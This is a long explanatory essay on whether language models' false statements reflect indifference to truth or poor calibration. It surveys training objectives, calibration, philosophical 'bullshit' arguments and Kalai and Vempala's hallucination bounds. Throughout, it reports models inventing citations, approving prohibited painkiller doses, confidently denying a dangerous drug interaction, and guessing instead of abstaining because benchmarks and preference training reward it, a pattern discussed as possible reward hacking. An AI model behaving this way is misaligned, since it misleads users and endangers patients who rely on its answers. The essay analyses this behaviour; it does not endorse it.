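# Invented references, wrong medical advice and fabricated photographs: do generative models lack a notion of truth, or are they badly calibrated?

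## How a language model comes to state something, and what it would mean to track truth

Generative models are programs trained on very large collections of text or images to produce new ones, and some of what they produce is false. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in scientific papers and estimated that 146,932 references to non-existent works would enter four large collections of papers in 2025 alone. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models, which approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the painkiller doses that the dosing rules prohibit. An apparent photograph of protesters with fireworks and Palestinian flags outside the Eiffel Tower spread in October 2026, but the fact-checking charity Full Fact reported in *Viral image of protesters waving Palestinian flags outside the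 Eiffel Tower* (2026) that an AI system had made it.

False or unsupported statements that a language model presents as fact are commonly called hallucinations, although the word suggests faulty perception, which is not involved. Rates vary widely between models. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon invented 3 of the 3,995 citations it gave from memory, while the small open model Qwen3-8B invented 19.2% of the sections it cited. Whether the remaining errors show that models lack any notion of truth or are only badly calibrated depends partly on how a model arrives at a statement.

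### From a question to an answer

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program cuts text into tokens, some of them whole words and some fragments. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the example of DEEPSEEK, which is split into D, EEP, SEE and K. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the day and month of the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew.

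The program turned the question into tokens, and from these the model computed a probability for each possible first token of the answer. The program then drew one token at random in proportion to those probabilities, a step called sampling. It added the token to the text and ran the model on the longer text, repeating this until the date was complete. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

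This loop contains no step that compares the date with a record of birthdays. The three answers differ because, when the probability is spread over many dates, each sample can land on a different one. Developers can set the program to always take the most likely token, which makes the answer repeat but doesn't make it correct. Sampling also affects wording more than substance. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, varied the sampling settings for a Llama model and got word-for-word the same response only 34% of the time, but they classified the responses the same way 85% of the time. Retrieval, in which the program first searches for documents and places them beside the question, changes the text the model works from but not the loop.

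### Where truth enters the training signal

The probabilities come from training, and the first stage, pretraining, consists of next-token prediction. The model reads a passage from the collection, gives a probability to the token that actually follows, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that this probability rises. The quantity it drives down is the cross-entropy loss,

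L = E[−log p(x)],

where p(x) is the probability that the model gives to a piece of training text x, and E is the average over the training text. For a single token, a probability of 0.5 costs about 0.69 (in natural logarithms) and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. The formula has no term for truth. A false sentence in the collection pulls on the model exactly as a true one does.

A language model picks up truths indirectly, from text by people who had looked, measured, argued and corrected one another. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, argues that a model can inherit the effects of those corrections. For example, Einstein's birthday appears in the training text many times and mostly correctly, so the most likely continuation is also the true one. What the model inherits depends on what the writers were correcting for, and Reynolds points out that a mass of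 propaganda can leave traces as lasting as those of a body of published measurements. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) notes that where the training text states a fact rarely or inconsistently, a false continuation can become more probable than the true one.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually through some mixture of three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example answers, still by next-token prediction, so the accuracy of those answers depends on how careful the people who prepared them were. In preference training, raters compare answers, and the procedure makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. This favours true answers only if raters check them. Raters often have no reason to check a reference, because an invented one looks as well supported as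 a real one to anyone who does not look it up, as Naboulsi (2026) observes in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*. Across twelve versions of open models, Naboulsi measured a fabrication rate of 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after it. However, the experiment did not vary the reward, and Naboulsi acknowledges that obedience to a request for sources could explain the results.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the one method in which correctness itself is the training signal. The model produces an answer, a simple program checks it against a known solution or runs the code, and the result becomes the reward. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes such rewards as "objective, usually binary, and outcome-based". The method now dominates the training of reasoning models, according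 to *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026). However, it covers only what a program can check. In Reynolds's example, a model that has learned arithmetic against a checker still cannot determine whether today's figure is right.

A right-or-wrong reward also gives no credit for abstaining. If developers had trained the model on the birthday question with one point for the correct date and none for anything else, a blind guess would have scored 1/365 of a point on average and "I don't know" would have scored nothing. Kalai and colleagues base their explanation of why hallucination persists on this difference.

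### Errors, fabrications, lies and stale answers

A model can state something false without inventing anything. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, describe a study in which ChatGPT confidently reported no interaction between the antiviral Paxlovid and the heart drug verapamil, a combination any prescriber would recognise as dangerous. Both drugs exist, but the chatbot's claim about them was false. Kim and colleagues would use the word "hallucination" only for confident errors like this one, and not for answers in which the model signals that it may be wrong, because a confident error gives the reader no cue to check. Only 35% of the hallucination papers they audited define the term this way.

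A fabrication is a hallucination that invents something, such as a paper, a court case or an event. Distinguishing fabrications from other hallucinations matters because checking whether a cited work exists only requires searching for it, while catching a misstated finding in a real paper requires reading the paper. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) separates invented references from real papers cited with wrong bibliographic details. Of the 19,815 false citations that *NitiBench+* counted across 33 models, 16,209 named a law that is not in the statute book, and the other 3,606 named a real law but a section it does not have.

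A lie requires a speaker who believes one thing and reports another in order to mislead, so a false or invented statement is not enough to show that a model lied. For this reason, Naboulsi does not claim strategic deception, which would require a model to represent the gap between what it believes and what it reports, and to act on that gap. Counting fake citations cannot show whether a model does this. Rewording the question gives slightly more evidence. Kim and colleagues found that some wrong answers become right when the question is paraphrased without adding information, which shows that the model had access to the correct answer all along. A model would need that access to lie, but an ordinary slip would produce the same result.

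Some false answers were true when developers collected the training data. A model whose training text ends before an election will keep naming the previous office-holder, and more training on the same text would only make it more confident. Reynolds attributes this to the fact that changes in the world after training cannot affect the model's output unless someone provides a way for them to do so, such as retrieval. By contrast, if doctors had already replaced a medical guideline when the data were collected, a model that repeats it is copying an error in the data. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, warn that such outdated text is plentiful because there is more old advice than new. Their physicians graded 888 chatbot answers on a form that puts "false" and "outdated" content under one heading, so the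 totals don't separate the two.

### Calibration

Confidence is the probability that a model gives to its answer being right, and a model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues use the standard example of a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of rain.

If a model gives 100 answers, each at 80% confidence, and 60 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points, because a calibrated model would have got 80 right. The model could close the gap by getting 20 more answers right. It could also give the same answers at 60% confidence, which would make it perfectly calibrated even though 40 of the answers would still be false.

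Researchers often summarize such gaps with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bands by confidence, measure the gap in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band. If the same model also gave 100 answers at 50% confidence and got 50 of them right, its expected calibration error would be (100 × 0.20 + 100 × 0) / 200, or 0.10.

A calibrated speaker can therefore be wrong most of the time. A model that knows nothing about people's birthdays and gives each date a probability of 1/365 is calibrated, but its guesses will be wrong for about 364 people in 365. Calibration also does not guarantee that a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is calibrated, but its confidence does not help the user tell which answers are wrong.

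Readers also need to know how confident a model is. Suppose a model gives 60% to one title for a dissertation and divides the rest among others. It samples one title and states it flatly, without showing the probability it gave the others. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a specific title and year, and none had either right. Calibration is a property of a model's internal probabilities and, as Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) put it in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, does not by itself reach the user.

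There are three common ways to measure a model's confidence: from its internal probabilities, from how often its repeated answers agree, and from what it states in words. These measures can disagree. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models asked for a direct answer are well calibrated over the meanings of their answers, and that post-training can break this calibration. A model can also repeat a wrong answer consistently. In the painkiller test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra agreed with its own most common answer in 93.6% of runs, but that answer was right for 54.8% of the questions. Kousar and colleagues found that consistency exceeded accuracy in all eight models, by 25 to 40 points.

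### Truth tracking

A system tracks truth when it says something because it is true, and would have said something else if it were not. Tracking concerns what an answer depends on, whereas calibration is a property of many answers taken together. Reynolds gives the example "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A calibrated instrument produces this sentence because of the lead, and would have shown a smaller number if the sample had contained less. A language model with only text to go on may produce the same sentence because such figures are common in reports of this kind, so its sentence could be true but would not have changed with the amount of lead in the sample.

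The philosopher Robert Nozick included "would have said otherwise" conditions like this in his theory of knowledge. Reynolds uses "tracking" more modestly, to mean patterned support that makes getting things right more than luck. In that sense, tracking comes in degrees and varies with the subject and over time. If Einstein had been born on another day, the books would have given that date, and a model trained on them probably would have too. A fact that changes after training has no such influence on the model. Sometimes an answer tracks the user's opinion instead of the truth, changing when the user voices a different view but not when the facts change.

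There are three views on how far language models meet this standard. The indifference view is that a model produces text that suits its context, regardless of whether the text is true. Philosophers who hold this view call the output bullshit, Harry Frankfurt's term for speech made without concern for whether it is true. The statistical view is that false answers are the errors any learner makes about facts it has seen too rarely, and that they persist because training and tests reward guessing. On this view, developers can reduce them, especially by changing what they reward. The partial-tracking view is that a model's internal activity and many of its answers do depend on the facts, but that this dependence doesn't reliably govern what the model states. Reynolds, who holds a version of this view, attributes the fault to a lack of ways to find and correct new errors, and calls for those rather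 than a better attitude.

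## The view that language models are indifferent to truth

The indifference view takes its central idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, which distinguishes bullshit from lying. A liar has to pay attention to the truth to steer people away from it, whereas a bullshitter speaks for some other purpose, such as making a good impression, and pays no attention to whether the words are true. In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) give the example of a student who tries to sound knowledgeable without having done the reading. The student's remarks are bullshit even if some of them are correct.

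Frankfurt distinguishes liars, who hide what they believe about the facts, from bullshitters, who hide what they are doing. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes his description of the bullshitter: "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise."

*Learning from AI's Bullshit* (Landes, 2025) shows why the difference between lying and indifference to truth matters to a listener, using the example of a friend who always claims to have slept less than he did. If the friend lies that he slept three hours, anyone who knows his habit can infer that he slept longer. If he has no idea how long he slept and picks three because it sounds low, a listener can't learn anything from his answer about how long he slept.

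### From next-token prediction to soft bullshit

In June 2024, Hicks, Humphries and Slater, then all at the University of Glasgow, published a paper applying Frankfurt's idea to ChatGPT. Times Higher Education reported that year that the paper had more than 400,000 reads, an unusually high number for academic philosophy.

They define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth, and divide it into hard bullshit, which is intended to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing, and soft bullshit, which lacks that intention. They read most of Frankfurt's discussion as requiring only indifference to truth. In places he also requires the intention to mislead, but some of his own examples lack it. In one, Wittgenstein's friend Fania Pascal tells him that she feels like a dog that has just been run over. She has no idea how such a dog feels, but she is hardly trying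 to deceive him about that. Humphries, in *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, says that the distinction depends on whether intentions are present.

Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit. They start from the sampling loop, in which no step checks the result against the world, and then consider two cases. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it has no intention to convey truths. If it does have intentions, its design suggests that it intends to produce convincing, humanlike text. Hicks and colleagues conclude that in both cases ChatGPT is indifferent to whether its statements are true.

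Proponents of this view accept that a likely continuation will often be true, because people write true sentences more often than they would by chance. But human bullshitters also get many things right, since some truth makes bullshit more convincing.

If ChatGPT is indifferent to truth simply because it has no intentions, the same seems to be true of a rock. Hicks and colleagues answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces meaningful sentences and appears to make assertions. Critics have not found this sufficient. According to Wyatt's *Output first*, Gunkel and Coghlan objected in 2025 that a human bullshitter can at least care about the truth, while it is highly contentious whether a language model can. The comparison with human bullshitters therefore risks treating the program as a person, which is the fault Hicks and colleagues find in the word "hallucination".

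*ChatGPT is not bullshit* (Routledge, 2025) raises a different objection, which Routledge also made in *Ethics and Information Technology*, the journal that published the original paper. Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive, and Routledge argues that the concept does not hold without one. An actor rehearsing a script is indifferent to the truth of the lines but isn't bullshitting. On his account, chatbots have no ulterior motive either.

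This objection counts more against the label "bullshit" than against the claim that chatbots are indifferent to truth. Hicks and colleagues define soft bullshit so that it needs no motive. Routledge can fairly reply that soft bullshit lacks the moral force of Frankfurt's term, but he would need a separate argument to show that a chatbot's statements depend on the truth.

The charge of hard bullshit is more ambitious, and Hicks says in *For Media Students and Professionals* that the three philosophers make it only "guardedly". It rests on the idea that a thing's function can amount to something like an intention. They argue that ChatGPT's function is to come across as an ordinary conversational partner with beliefs and an agenda, and that it therefore misleads people about what it is. They also appeal to Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system's behaviour by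 treating it as if it had beliefs and wants. They think people will predict ChatGPT better if they treat it as wanting to seem like a person rather than wanting to convey facts. Hicks and colleagues concede that all this requires controversial views about minds. Most of the debate concerns the charge of soft bullshit, which doesn't require those views.

### Whether text alone gives access to what it is about

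An older argument reaches the stronger conclusion that a system trained only on text cannot aim at the truth about Paris, because it has no access to Paris. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that nothing can learn meaning from form alone. Form here means words and their arrangement, and meaning includes the connection between words and things outside language.

In their thought experiment, two English speakers talk through an underwater cable while a hyper-intelligent octopus listens in. The octopus knows no English but is very good at detecting patterns, and in time it predicts accurately how one speaker will answer the other. But it has never seen any of the things they discuss, so it could not pick out the object a given word refers to if it were shown a set of them. In 2021 Bender and other colleagues gave this idea its best-known name when they called language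 models "stochastic parrots", systems that reproduce patterns of words by probability without grasping what the words are about. Cappelen and Dever (2025) quote the octopus thought experiment in *Going Whole Hog* in order to attack it.

Cappelen and Dever reply that the test is far too strict, because people fail it all the time. Cappelen and Dever themselves have never been to the Tianzi mountains in China, yet they can ask questions and write about them. In an example from Saul Kripke, a speaker who is completely wrong about who Gödel was can still use the name to refer to Gödel. Externalist theories of reference hold that a word refers to a thing through a chain of use that leads back to it, and that a speaker can join the chain without being able to recognize the thing. Training text would connect a model to Paris in the same way, through people who had been there. *Language Models Model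 Language* (2025) makes the broader objection that critics such as Bender judge these systems by criteria taken from specific and contestable theories of language.

Cappelen and Dever also dismiss the octopus argument on the ground that users, over billions of conversations, have judged that ChatGPT understands them. This reply is weaker, because users would make the same judgement about a program that merely produced convincing text.

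The argument from form still has defenders. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) holds that the meaning of a language model's output cannot matter to the model, that truth is therefore not a relevant criterion for its responses, and that strictly speaking it cannot make mistakes. One can hold the indifference view without going this far. Hicks and colleagues note wide agreement that ChatGPT's sentences typically mean something. A bluffing student also uses words that refer to real books and people. If externalism is right, a model can make claims about Paris, but it is still an open question whether the model makes them because they are true.

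### What training gives a model to aim at

Cappelen and Dever argue that ChatGPT does aim at truth. Philosophers usually explain the aims of things without minds by evolution or design. A heart has the aim of circulating blood because evolution favoured hearts that did so, and an orange juicer has the aim of extracting juice because its designers intended it to. Neither explanation fits a language model well, because it has no ancestors and its designers do not choose its internal numbers one by one.

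Cappelen and Dever propose that a history of training can also create an aim, provided that it keeps or discards features by a standard of success. Training a language model does this by keeping the settings that score well. The people who wrote the training text mostly intended to say true things, so the text is largely true, and a model trained on it produces largely true output. They conclude that the model has acquired truth as an aim, much as a child does by growing up among people who mostly tell the truth.

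This account's weak point is its standard of success, because pretraining rewards successful prediction whether or not the text is true. Evolution favoured hearts because they pump blood, and the sound they make is a by-product. Truth in a model's output might similarly be a by-product of successful prediction.

Hicks and colleagues rely on much the same theory of aims when they argue that ChatGPT produces hard bullshit. They compare its development to artificial selection and say that selection can give a process the kind of direction that intentions have. But they think the process selected for passing as a conversational partner, whereas Cappelen and Dever think it selected for truth. If this theory is right, the dispute depends on what training rewards, which differs between stages.

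*The Polite Liar* (2025) attributes the indifference to post-training, specifically to training on human ratings. Developers use those ratings to build a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer, and then adjust the language model to score well on it. The paper argues that this creates "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient", meaning that becoming more truthful does not in itself raise the score. This describes the danger well but overstates it. Raters who check facts will prefer accurate answers, and Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, count factual accuracy among the things that developers want from this stage. Experimenters can measure whether post-training increases disregard for truth.

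Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards only correct answers, is a bigger problem for the view. Gunkel and Coghlan object that models tuned for correctness appear to track truth, so calling them wholly indifferent is misleading. The theory of aims that Hicks and colleagues use supports this objection. If selection for seeming human gives a model the aim of seeming human, then selection for correct answers should give it the aim of answering correctly, at least in mathematics and programming. Their description of ChatGPT as a system for producing convincing text fitted the training of 2024 better than it fits current reasoning models, but it still applies where no program can check the answer, as with the title of an obscure dissertation.

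Absurd answers look like evidence that a model does not aim at truth. When Cappelen and Dever asked ChatGPT 3.5 for the record for crossing the English Channel on foot, it named Dave Yeates, who had supposedly done it in 1975 in about 5 hours and 2 minutes. When they then asked whether anyone could cross the Channel on foot, it answered that this was impossible. The philosopher Emma Borg, whom they quote, concludes from such behaviour that the norm governing these outputs is plausibility, not truth, and that the outputs are meaningful but are not assertions.

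Cappelen and Dever answer that people are also inconsistent, biased and given to making things up. An eight-year-old contradicts herself and invents stories, but no one concludes that she has no beliefs. This is a good reply to anyone who infers indifference from errors alone, but it isn't positive evidence that a model aims at truth. They also report ChatGPT's statement that it always aims to be accurate, which isn't such evidence either, because a hard bullshitter would say the same.

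### What could count against the view

The indifference view concerns what a system aims at, so its holders do not have to show that the system is often wrong. Hicks and colleagues restated their case in the Scientific American article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, where they wrote that ChatGPT is "bullshitting even when it says true things". A model that answered 99 questions in 100 correctly could still be indifferent, so a falling hallucination rate would not refute the view.

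Some people who hold this view, however, draw a conclusion from it that can be tested by measuring models' accuracy. Landes advises people not to trust a model's statements on their own, and to rely on models only for things they can check themselves, such as whether a piece of code runs or whether a moral argument is any good. His comparison with the friend who guesses how long he slept suggests that a model's statements are no evidence for what they state. That is too strong for current models. In the Thai law test *NitiBench+*, Gemini 4 Carbon almost never invented a citation, so its citation of a section of Thai law is very good evidence that the section exists.

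Routledge explains how a system that lacks understanding can still be informative. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, but it helps people find geographic north because the field roughly lines up with it. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the word that makes the sentence true. How closely probability matches truth depends on the training data and later tuning. Hicks and colleagues had already conceded something close to this in 2024, when they wrote that ChatGPT tracks truth "indirectly, and incidentally" where it does so at all. The two sides therefore agree on much of the mechanism but disagree about whether a system that depends on the truth so indirectly is still indifferent to it. Hicks and colleagues appear not to have answered Routledge or their other 2025 critics in print.

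Whether any evidence could count against the view depends on the argument for it. If a model is indifferent to truth simply because it has no attitudes, then no improvement in its behaviour matters, and a critic would have to show that it has attitudes after all. If the argument is instead that nothing in the process responds to truth, evidence could show that it is wrong. In Scientific American, the three philosophers write that there is little reason to think ChatGPT's outputs are connected to any internal representation. Researchers can test this with probes, and can also test whether what a model represents as true affects what it states.

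Philosophers have also proposed a definition of bullshitting that mentions no attitudes and includes such a test. On this definition, a system bullshits if it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. A bare language model does this by default. Developers could stop it by adding guardrails, such as a step that compares a draft answer with reference texts before the user sees it, or one that passes calculations to conventional software. The system's sources might be poor and its answer wrong, but it would no longer be bullshitting, just as a person who consults a bad encyclopaedia is not.

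Hicks and colleagues doubt that connecting a model to a database changes its nature. The model writes its query as it writes everything else, by predicting likely text, and then uses the result as more text to build on. They point to GPT-4, which often failed to put problems into a form that the mathematical software Wolfram Alpha could use. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) adds that a model can override the documents it retrieves, because it draws on far more language than any set of reference documents contains. Both points show that checks can fail, which the definition allows. They would support the charge of indifference only if the retrieved facts made no systematic difference to the answers. Developers can test this by changing a fact in the documents and seeing whether the answer changes with it.

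### The dispute over the word "hallucination"

Hicks and colleagues object to the word "hallucination" for several reasons. It implies that language models perceive things. In their example, Macbeth sees a dagger that isn't there because his normally reliable eyesight has gone wrong, but ChatGPT does not perceive anything. They also worry that the term will lead engineers to try the wrong remedy, better input, because that is the obvious cure for misperception. And calling a program's errors hallucinations makes it sound like an agent, so the people who build and use it can more easily escape blame.

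Their most important objection is that nothing unusual happens when ChatGPT says something false, because the same process produces its true statements. Landes likewise complains that the word makes it sound as if the system has a defect when it is working as designed. Hicks and colleagues reject "confabulation", which the journalist Benj Edwards prefers, for a similar reason. In psychology, confabulating means filling a gap in memory with something convincing, without intending to deceive. Applied to ChatGPT, the word suggests that the system fills gaps only when its answer is false.

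A model's internal state may differ between recalling a fact that appeared thousands of times in its training data and making up a date, even though the same sampling loop produces every answer. Similarly, a calculator uses the same circuits for every sum, but a technician may still be able to tell a reliable result from one affected by a failing component.

Pantsar and Fabry reject all three words, including "bullshit". They argue that a metaphor helps only if it uses something people understand to explain something they don't. It can fail because the two things are too unlike, as in "snakes are just big worms", because there is no workable way to match their parts, or because the familiar thing is itself obscure, as in "life is hell". They accept the word "mistakes". A model learns general patterns, so it will get some things wrong when they fit those patterns badly. This account needs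 no comparison with a human mind, and it comes close to the statistical view.

Wyatt, in a talk that draws on work from 2026, keeps the word "bullshit" but applies it to a model's output instead of its aims. He defines an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry as bullshit if it does not further any of the inquiry's aims. If ChatGPT lists five recent articles on theories of truth and none of them exists, the list is bullshit, but a report in which Claude identifies real flaws in a draft paper's arguments is not. Hicks and colleagues would have to call both answers bullshit, so their term doesn't help a user decide which one to trust.

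Wyatt also says that a system is bullshitting when its process produces bullshit more often than not. By that standard, the invented citations in *NitiBench+* would not show that even the small model Qwen3-8B is bullshitting, since most of the sections it cited exist. But a definition based only on outputs cannot distinguish a system that responds to the truth from one that is merely lucky. A description can also be bullshit even when its writer responds to the truth, as in a case Wyatt borrows from the philosopher Florian Cova. A waiter in Nice describes a dish as "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence", and it turns out to be sardines in oil. The name is bullshit, although whoever wrote the menu chose it to match what was on the plate.

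## The view that false statements are statistical errors that can be reduced

The statistical view treats false statements as a learner's ordinary errors, which can be explained without asking what a model aims at. Adam Tauman Kalai of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a model that predicts text well must state falsehoods of a certain kind at a certain rate. They and two colleagues later generalized the proof and offered an explanation of why the falsehoods survive post-training.

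### Why a good predictor makes things up

Kalai and Vempala's proof covers only arbitrary facts, which no one can work out from other facts. Their example is a report that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. A model that has read nothing about this lunch cannot tell whether it took place. But a model can learn the rule behind an inequality such as 572 < 120523 and apply it to numbers it has never seen, so there is no statistical reason for it to get such systematic facts wrong.

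A phone keyboard is useful if it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna". But if a program samples from the same probabilities to write whole sentences about people's lunches, most sentences will be false, because most lunches it could describe never happened.

The proof depends on an unusual sense of calibration. Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability turn up, on average, with that same probability in real text, whereas the usual sense compares a model's confidence with its accuracy. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration in their sense.

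Suppose one in five new reports of lunches would describe a lunch that doesn't appear in the training text. About a fifth of a calibrated model's reports must then also describe lunches that don't appear there. The model has no information about which of these lunches took place, and the false possibilities vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that fifth will be false.

To estimate how much the training text leaves out, Kalai and Vempala use a method that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, which counts the facts that appear exactly once. Imagine removing one document from the collection and checking whether its fact appears anywhere else. If it doesn't, the fact would have been new to someone who had read all the other documents. The share of documents for which this is so is a good estimate of how often the next document will contain something new. Kalai and Vempala call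 this share the monofact estimate, MF. Their simplest bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

hallucination rate ≥ MF − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n.

The hallucination rate here is the share of the model's statements of this type that are false. Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in text. The next term compares the number of true statements of this type with the number of plausible false ones and is tiny for lunches. The last term allows for chance in a sample of n documents and shrinks as the collection grows. If half of all posts about lunches appear only once, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it reports.

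The proof assumes conditions that favor the model, in which all the training text is true, the world never changes, each document contains at most one fact, and no misleading question prompts the answer. Kalai and Vempala conclude that even an ideal, superintelligent model would hallucinate if its goal were to predict text. They also show that the bound is nearly as high as it can be, because a simple program that memorizes the facts it has seen can be almost perfectly calibrated and still state falsehoods at a rate no higher than the monofact estimate.

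The simplest bound also assumes that all unmentioned statements are equally likely to be true and would turn up equally often. This assumption fails for people who eat the same lunch every day, and a model that learns their habits can guess correctly. Without the assumption that the statements turn up equally often, the error term grows with the size of the training collection. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this weaker bound becomes vacuous when the collection is large enough.

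In "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate", Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable. Their proof covers models that match the frequencies of text, which pretraining makes models do. Post-training can reduce falsehoods by moving a model away from those frequencies.

### From producing statements to judging them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* generalized the argument in 2025, and its final version appeared in Nature in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) relate producing text to the easier task of answering "Is it valid?" about a finished statement. A model that produces only valid statements must in effect be able to tell them from invalid ones, so a model that can't do this will also make errors in the text it produces.

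They split a set of plausible texts into valid texts, V, and errors, E. The training text follows a distribution p that contains no errors, and the model has its own distribution, p̂. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to the texts in E.

They then construct a test for judging validity. Half of its examples come from the training text, and the other half are errors drawn from E with equal chances. The model's own probabilities serve as the judge. A text x counts as valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The share of the test that this judge gets wrong is err_iiv, short for the "is it valid" misclassification rate. The theorem is

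err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, which is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The term δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts that the judge counts as valid and the total probability of those texts in the training distribution. If the judge gets 10% of the test wrong, the model's error rate is at least 20% minus these two terms.

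The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the test, in which each error has a share of 1/(2|E|). The judge wrongly accepts an error only if the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice that share.

The judge can also wrongly reject valid statements because the model gives them low probabilities. A calibrated model gives low-probability texts about the same total probability as they have in the training text. Each valid one gets at most 1/|E|, so the few valid ones account for little of that total, and most of it goes to errors.

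Kalai and colleagues also show why pretraining should keep δ small. If the model gave its high-probability texts too much or too little total probability, multiplying their probabilities by a common factor would lower the cross-entropy loss. Training would normally make such a simple improvement.

The inequality relates one error rate to another but doesn't explain why a model would judge badly. A model judges arbitrary facts badly because the data contain no pattern to learn. In other cases the model doesn't suit the task. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

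A trigram model, an older kind of language model, predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", because it uses only the words "out of". If half the sentences begin with "She" and half with "He", it must get at least half of them wrong, however much text it was trained on. Kalai and colleagues also list false training text, questions unlike those in the training data, and problems that are too hard to compute as causes of error.

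### If 20% of birthdays appear once

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound that improves on the earlier one by allowing for questions and for the answer "I don't know". They define the singleton rate, sr, as the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N, the total number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

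Here |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to a question c, and "min" is the smallest such number across the questions. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers, ignoring leap years.

Suppose the training data contain 100 million examples that each give a person's birthday, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The singleton rate is then 0.20. The second term is 2/364, or about 0.005, and the third is about 0.015. If the model is perfectly calibrated (δ = 0), it will give a wrong date at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues round this to "at least 20%", which is reasonable only for very large collections. With one million examples, the third term rises to about 0.118 and the bound falls to less than 8%.

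The same theorem shows that an efficient, calibrated program exists with an error rate of at most sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N, which is about 20.1% for the 100 million examples. On statistical grounds alone, the lowest error rate of a calibrated model is therefore between 18% and 20.1%.

The model may have memorized the birthdays that appear once, so its wrong answers need not be about those people. By Turing's reasoning, the single mentions indicate that about 20% of new birthday questions will be about people whose birthdays never appear in the training data. The model can only guess at these, and it will be right once in 365 times. The 20% is a share of questions, not people, so Einstein's birthday counts many times because it comes up often.

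Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the problem, because a calibrated model will abstain only about as often as the text does. If it abstained for every unfamiliar name, its answers would no longer match the text and δ would be large. This is why Kalai and colleagues write that well-trained assistants "should be poorly calibrated", by which they mean calibration to text. An assistant that gives birthdays only when it knows them departs from the frequencies of text, but its confidence can match its accuracy perfectly. In the theorem's sense, a pretrained model invents birthdays because it is well calibrated, so calling hallucinating models "badly calibrated" makes sense only if it refers to the match between confidence and accuracy.

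Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns (2025) largely confirm the predicted relationship between hallucination, singletons and calibration.

### Why a guess beats a blank

Post-training can teach a model to abstain, but assistants still guess. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to right-or-wrong scoring, under which only a guess can score points, as in the birthday example. They compare models to students taking an exam marked this way, who should never leave an answer blank.

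"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten influential benchmarks and finds that nine score answers only as right or wrong. The exception, WildBench, gives partial credit for admitting uncertainty. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would choose o4-mini. But o4-mini answers almost every question and is wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors.

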